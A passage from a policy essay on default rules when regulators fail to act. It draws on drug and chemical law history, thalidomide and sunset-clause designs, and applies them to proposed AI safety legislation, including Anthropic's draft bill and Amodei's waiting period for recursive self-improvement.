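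Section 215 was due to expire on June 1, 2015. In May, the House voted 338 to 88 to renew it without the bulk collection. Senate leaders wanted to extend it unchanged, but Rand Paul blocked their short extensions. The power lapsed, and on June 2 the Senate passed the House bill 67 to 32. Besides the deadline, Congress faced pressure from a federal appeals court ruling in May that the law did not authorize the bulk collection.

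Paul had the same kind of leverage in both cases, but the lapse of the surveillance power gave people back some privacy, while the lapse of the chemical programme took the protection of compulsory inspections away from people who lived near chemical plants. A few holdouts can therefore do more harm by letting an inspection law lapse than by letting a surveillance power lapse.

This suggests giving an AI regulator's most intrusive powers an expiry date while letting its testing and reporting continue. But some powers both restrict a company and protect the public. If an order blocking the release of a dangerous AI model expires because nobody renews it, the company can then release the model. So it matters both whether the regulator's powers expire by default and what the company may do if the regulator makes no decision.

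### When the regulator does nothing

The US Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. To sell a new drug, a company had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an application with evidence that the drug was safe. The application took effect after 60 days unless the agency objected. The agency could extend the period to 180 days or refuse the application after a hearing, but in either case an official had to act in time.

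In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany and Britain. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the month before. She found the safety evidence too thin and told the company that its application was incomplete. When the company resubmitted it, the 60 days started again. Richardson-Merrell sent more data and complained to her superiors, but Kelsey kept asking for better evidence. In early 1961 she read in a British journal that some patients had developed nerve damage, and she asked the company to show that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

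That November the German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide after doctors linked it to severe birth defects. The drug had harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Richardson-Merrell withdrew its American application in March 1962.

Under the 1938 rule, thalidomide stayed off the American market only because Kelsey intervened before each deadline. A busier or more trusting reviewer could have let the drug through by missing a single deadline. The rule also covered only sales, so Richardson-Merrell could distribute thalidomide as an experimental drug without the agency's permission. It had given more than two million tablets to over a thousand doctors. At least 17 American babies were born with defects linked to thalidomide.

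In October 1962 Congress reversed the default. A company now had to wait for the FDA's approval and show that its drug worked. The law still set a deadline for the agency, but a company could no longer start selling a drug just because the agency had missed it.

This protection also made patients wait longer for new drugs. By the 1980s many reviews took more than two years, and in 1988 AIDS activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters because patients were dying while they waited. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Critics replied that the decline had begun earlier and had also occurred in other countries. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, but it did not restore automatic approval. By the end of the decade a typical review took about a year.

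Congress changed the default for new industrial chemicals much later. Until then, under a 1976 law, a manufacturer notified the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and could generally start production after 90 days unless the agency intervened. Most notices contained no test data, which made it harder for the agency to object. The agency could demand tests if it showed that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk, but that was also difficult to show without data.

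Since June 2016 the agency has had to reach a decision on each new chemical before production can start. If it misses the deadline, it must refund the manufacturer's fee, but the manufacturer still has to wait. The agency soon had a backlog, and in 2023 the Government Accountability Office found that the agency usually missed the 90-day deadline. These delays now hurt manufacturers, whereas under the old rule they might have harmed people exposed to an untested chemical.

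The default also affects how much a company tells the regulator. A company that needs approval has a reason to answer questions quickly and supply good data. If it only has to wait for a deadline to pass, a slow or incomplete answer may help it, unless the regulator can restart the waiting period, as Kelsey did.

### Two proposals for AI

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the bill, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess the largest developers and their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing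 the assessment.

Under Anthropic's proposed bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

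The department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block anything, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would cause the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the bill does not require the court to weigh the harm from leaving the model available. A court order could halt a model for 45 days, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026).

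In this design, a dangerous model stays available if the evaluator misses the danger, the department does not file a case, or the judge is unconvinced. If each of the three acts correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, the government blocks a dangerous model only 51% of the time. If the developer instead needed approval from all three, a dangerous model would get through less than 1% of the time. But that rule would also hold back more than a quarter of safe models if each of the three approved a safe model 90% of the time.

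| Rule | What happens if the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|
| Drug law of 1938 | The company may sell the drug after 60 days |
| Drug law since 1962 | The company may not sell the drug |
| Chemicals law of 1976 | The company may start production after 90 days |
| Chemicals law since 2016 | The company may not start production |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The model stays available |
| Amodei's proposed waiting period | The developer may use the model to help build the next one after 60 to 90 days |

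A court hearing does protect developers, because a judge would make it harder for an administration to use a safety law to punish a company it disliked. The government effectively took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026, and Hashim thinks the bill reflects the company's wish to defend itself against a capricious executive. The bill could keep that protection and still reverse the default. For example, the government could halt a model immediately for two weeks, and the order would end unless a judge extended it. The FRONTIER Act, the narrower House bill of July 2026, is closer to this because it would let the commerce secretary issue a temporary order.

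The better default depends on how much harm a model could do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 100 new models is dangerous, that a dangerous model would cause $10 billion in damage, and that holding back a safe one would cost $50 million. If the regulator fails to finish a review, the expected cost is $100 million if the model is released anyway and about $50 million if it is held back. If a dangerous model would cause only $1 billion in damage, the minimum in Anthropic's bill, the expected cost of release falls to $10 million, and release becomes the better default. The two defaults are about equal at $5 billion. The calculation leaves out irreparable harm, and including it would strengthen the case for holding models back.

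The draft bill would also be hard to update. Hashim reports that it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and that it would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress then did nothing, nobody could strengthen the rules. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would revise the wording on state laws. He added, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that some newer ideas, including those on slowing AI development, were not yet ready for legislation.

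### Amodei's waiting period

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline of such legislation on November 30. One part concerns *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build still better ones. Under his proposal, a developer that produces a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially, according to the passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

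The waiting period works like the 60 days in the 1938 drug law. Development slows without anyone in government having to act, which is an advantage over the leaked bill. But if the agency is short of staff or has no director, the wait still ends on schedule and the developer can deploy the model. In those 60 to 90 days, the agency would have to obtain access, run tests, interpret the results and decide whether they justified more time.

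A legislature could make the waiting period safer without requiring approval for every model. The wait could begin only when the developer has given the agency complete test results, much as Kelsey restarted her review period when the evidence was inadequate. Or it could last until an independent evaluator confirms that the tests are finished, even if the evaluator has no power to judge whether the model is safe enough. Either version would give the developer a reason to cooperate quickly. The law would also have to specify who decides whether a model is "significantly" more capable, because a developer that decided this itself could avoid the wait.

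Other parts of Amodei's outline go further. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) lists mandatory testing by the government or licensed evaluators, with power to block both releases and internal training. Developers would also have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. A company could then no longer avoid the rules by keeping a model in-house, which would close a gap like the one that let thalidomide reach American patients. Another principle would block models whose capabilities had advanced without matching gains in safety. Whether it worked like the 1962 drug law would depend on whether the developer had to prove those gains or the government had to prove they were missing.

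According to the essay text reproduced in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also wants a federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and says complying with it should not shield companies from lawsuits. The outline therefore leaves states free to act if Congress fails to update the law, whereas the leaked bill would have stopped them.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei considers even this enough to keep a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and that the company may lengthen it. Häggström calculates that if six more generations of models led to an AI that nobody could control, six 14-day waits would delay that point by only 84 days. With waits of 60 to 90 days, the delay would be about 12 to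 18 months. Both figures assume that developers make no progress while they wait, but they could continue with older models and human researchers.

The voluntary version also has a weaker default, because Anthropic can shorten it without anyone else's consent. According to Parekh, Amodei describes the company's steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

### Designs that do not depend on a last-minute vote

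Legislators can get some of the benefits of an expiry date without losing a useful safeguard because they were too busy to renew it. Several designs do this by changing what happens if nobody acts.

| Design | If nobody acts | Main cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required review, with continuation | The law stays in force | Officials can ignore the review | Reviews under the EU's AI Act |
| Tacit extension | The power continues for another fixed period | An outdated power can continue too | Article 97 of the AI Act |
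| Guaranteed renewal vote | The vote takes place, but the law needs a fallback in case it does not | Legislators may have little time and no chance to amend | Britain's Coronavirus Act |
| Grace period | The body keeps its powers for a set time after expiry | Legislators feel less pressure to decide | Texas agencies |
| Fee funding | Money comes in as long as the power to charge fees lasts | The regulator depends on the companies it regulates | US drug reviews |
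| Members who stay until replaced | Seats stay filled | Presidents and senators can put off replacing them | Federal Election Commission |
| Public reasons before ending a safeguard | The safeguard stays in force | Officials find it harder to remove a bad rule | US airbag rule |

A required review is the easiest of these to add to a permanent law, but its value depends on who has to respond. The European Commission must check each year whether the AI Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses need changing. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Schrepel, 2025) studied eight EU digital laws and found that six used phrases such as "where appropriate", which made their reviews or revisions largely optional. In all eight, only the Commission could start a revision. Schrepel proposes letting national authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups trigger a review when AI passes a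 set threshold. That would make neglect less likely, but the Commission might have to answer many weak requests.

American agencies have had mixed results with similar reviews. Nine examined more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 but changed very little, according to Frazier. A later study of 22 agencies found that they revised, clarified or removed text in 90% of cases. A law could make an AI review harder to ignore by requiring the regulator to propose a change or publish its reasons for keeping the old rule. For thresholds that go out of date quickly, it could also let the regulator's proposal take effect unless the legislature objected.

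Tacit extension, as in Article 97, suits powers that legislators want to reconsider regularly but would rather not lose. In the United States, where one chamber cannot end such a power alone, tacit extension would be almost the same as a permanent law with regular reviews.

A guaranteed vote stops a committee chair from quietly letting a law lapse. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 gave ministers wide emergency powers for two years and required the House of Commons to vote every six months on whether they should continue. In September 2020 members voted 330 to 24 to keep them. But they had only 90 minutes for the debate and had to accept or reject the temporary powers as a whole. Congress could also avoid a guaranteed vote, because either chamber can change its own procedures, as the House did in 2025 to avoid a vote on the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada. The law for an AI testing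 office should therefore also keep the office open if the vote does not take place.

Grace periods help most when a majority of legislators want to renew a law but are late. A grace period of 60 days would have covered both lapses of the information-sharing law. It would do little for a law like the one behind the chemical standards, which Congress had not revived after two years. Legislators might also treat the end of the grace period as the real deadline.

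Fees can protect an office from a late budget, but only if it can spend them without yearly approval. The FDA's drug fees do not fully meet this condition, because Congress must appropriate them each year and renew the power to collect them every five years. In 2017 the agency nearly sent layoff notices to thousands of employees before Congress acted. In 2022 Congress passed the renewal in a stopgap funding bill on the day the old one was due to expire. Before each renewal the agency also negotiates its performance goals with the drug industry, which gives the companies that pay for reviews some influence over how the agency conducts them. An AI testing office would have only a handful of large fee payers, so it could run short of money if one stopped cooperating. A fee fixed by law and based on a developer's revenue would reduce that risk.

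A holdover rule prevents some quorum failures, but it also lets a president and Senate who like the current members avoid choosing new ones. A limit of two or three years on holdover service would put some pressure on them to act, but the seats would be empty if they still didn't.

Requiring public reasons puts the burden on whoever wants to end a safeguard. In 1981 the US traffic safety agency cancelled a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Two years later the Supreme Court held that the agency had not adequately explained its decision, and in 1984 the government issued a new version of the rule. The requirement to give reasons had force because companies harmed by the cancellation could sue and a court could overturn the agency's decision.

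A duty to give reasons is much weaker if nobody can reverse the decision. US law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and misconduct inside an agency. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 of them without meeting these requirements. That September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. If Congress wanted to protect an AI testing programme with a similar duty, it could provide that the programme keeps running, despite any order to close it, until the reasons are public and the notice period has passed.
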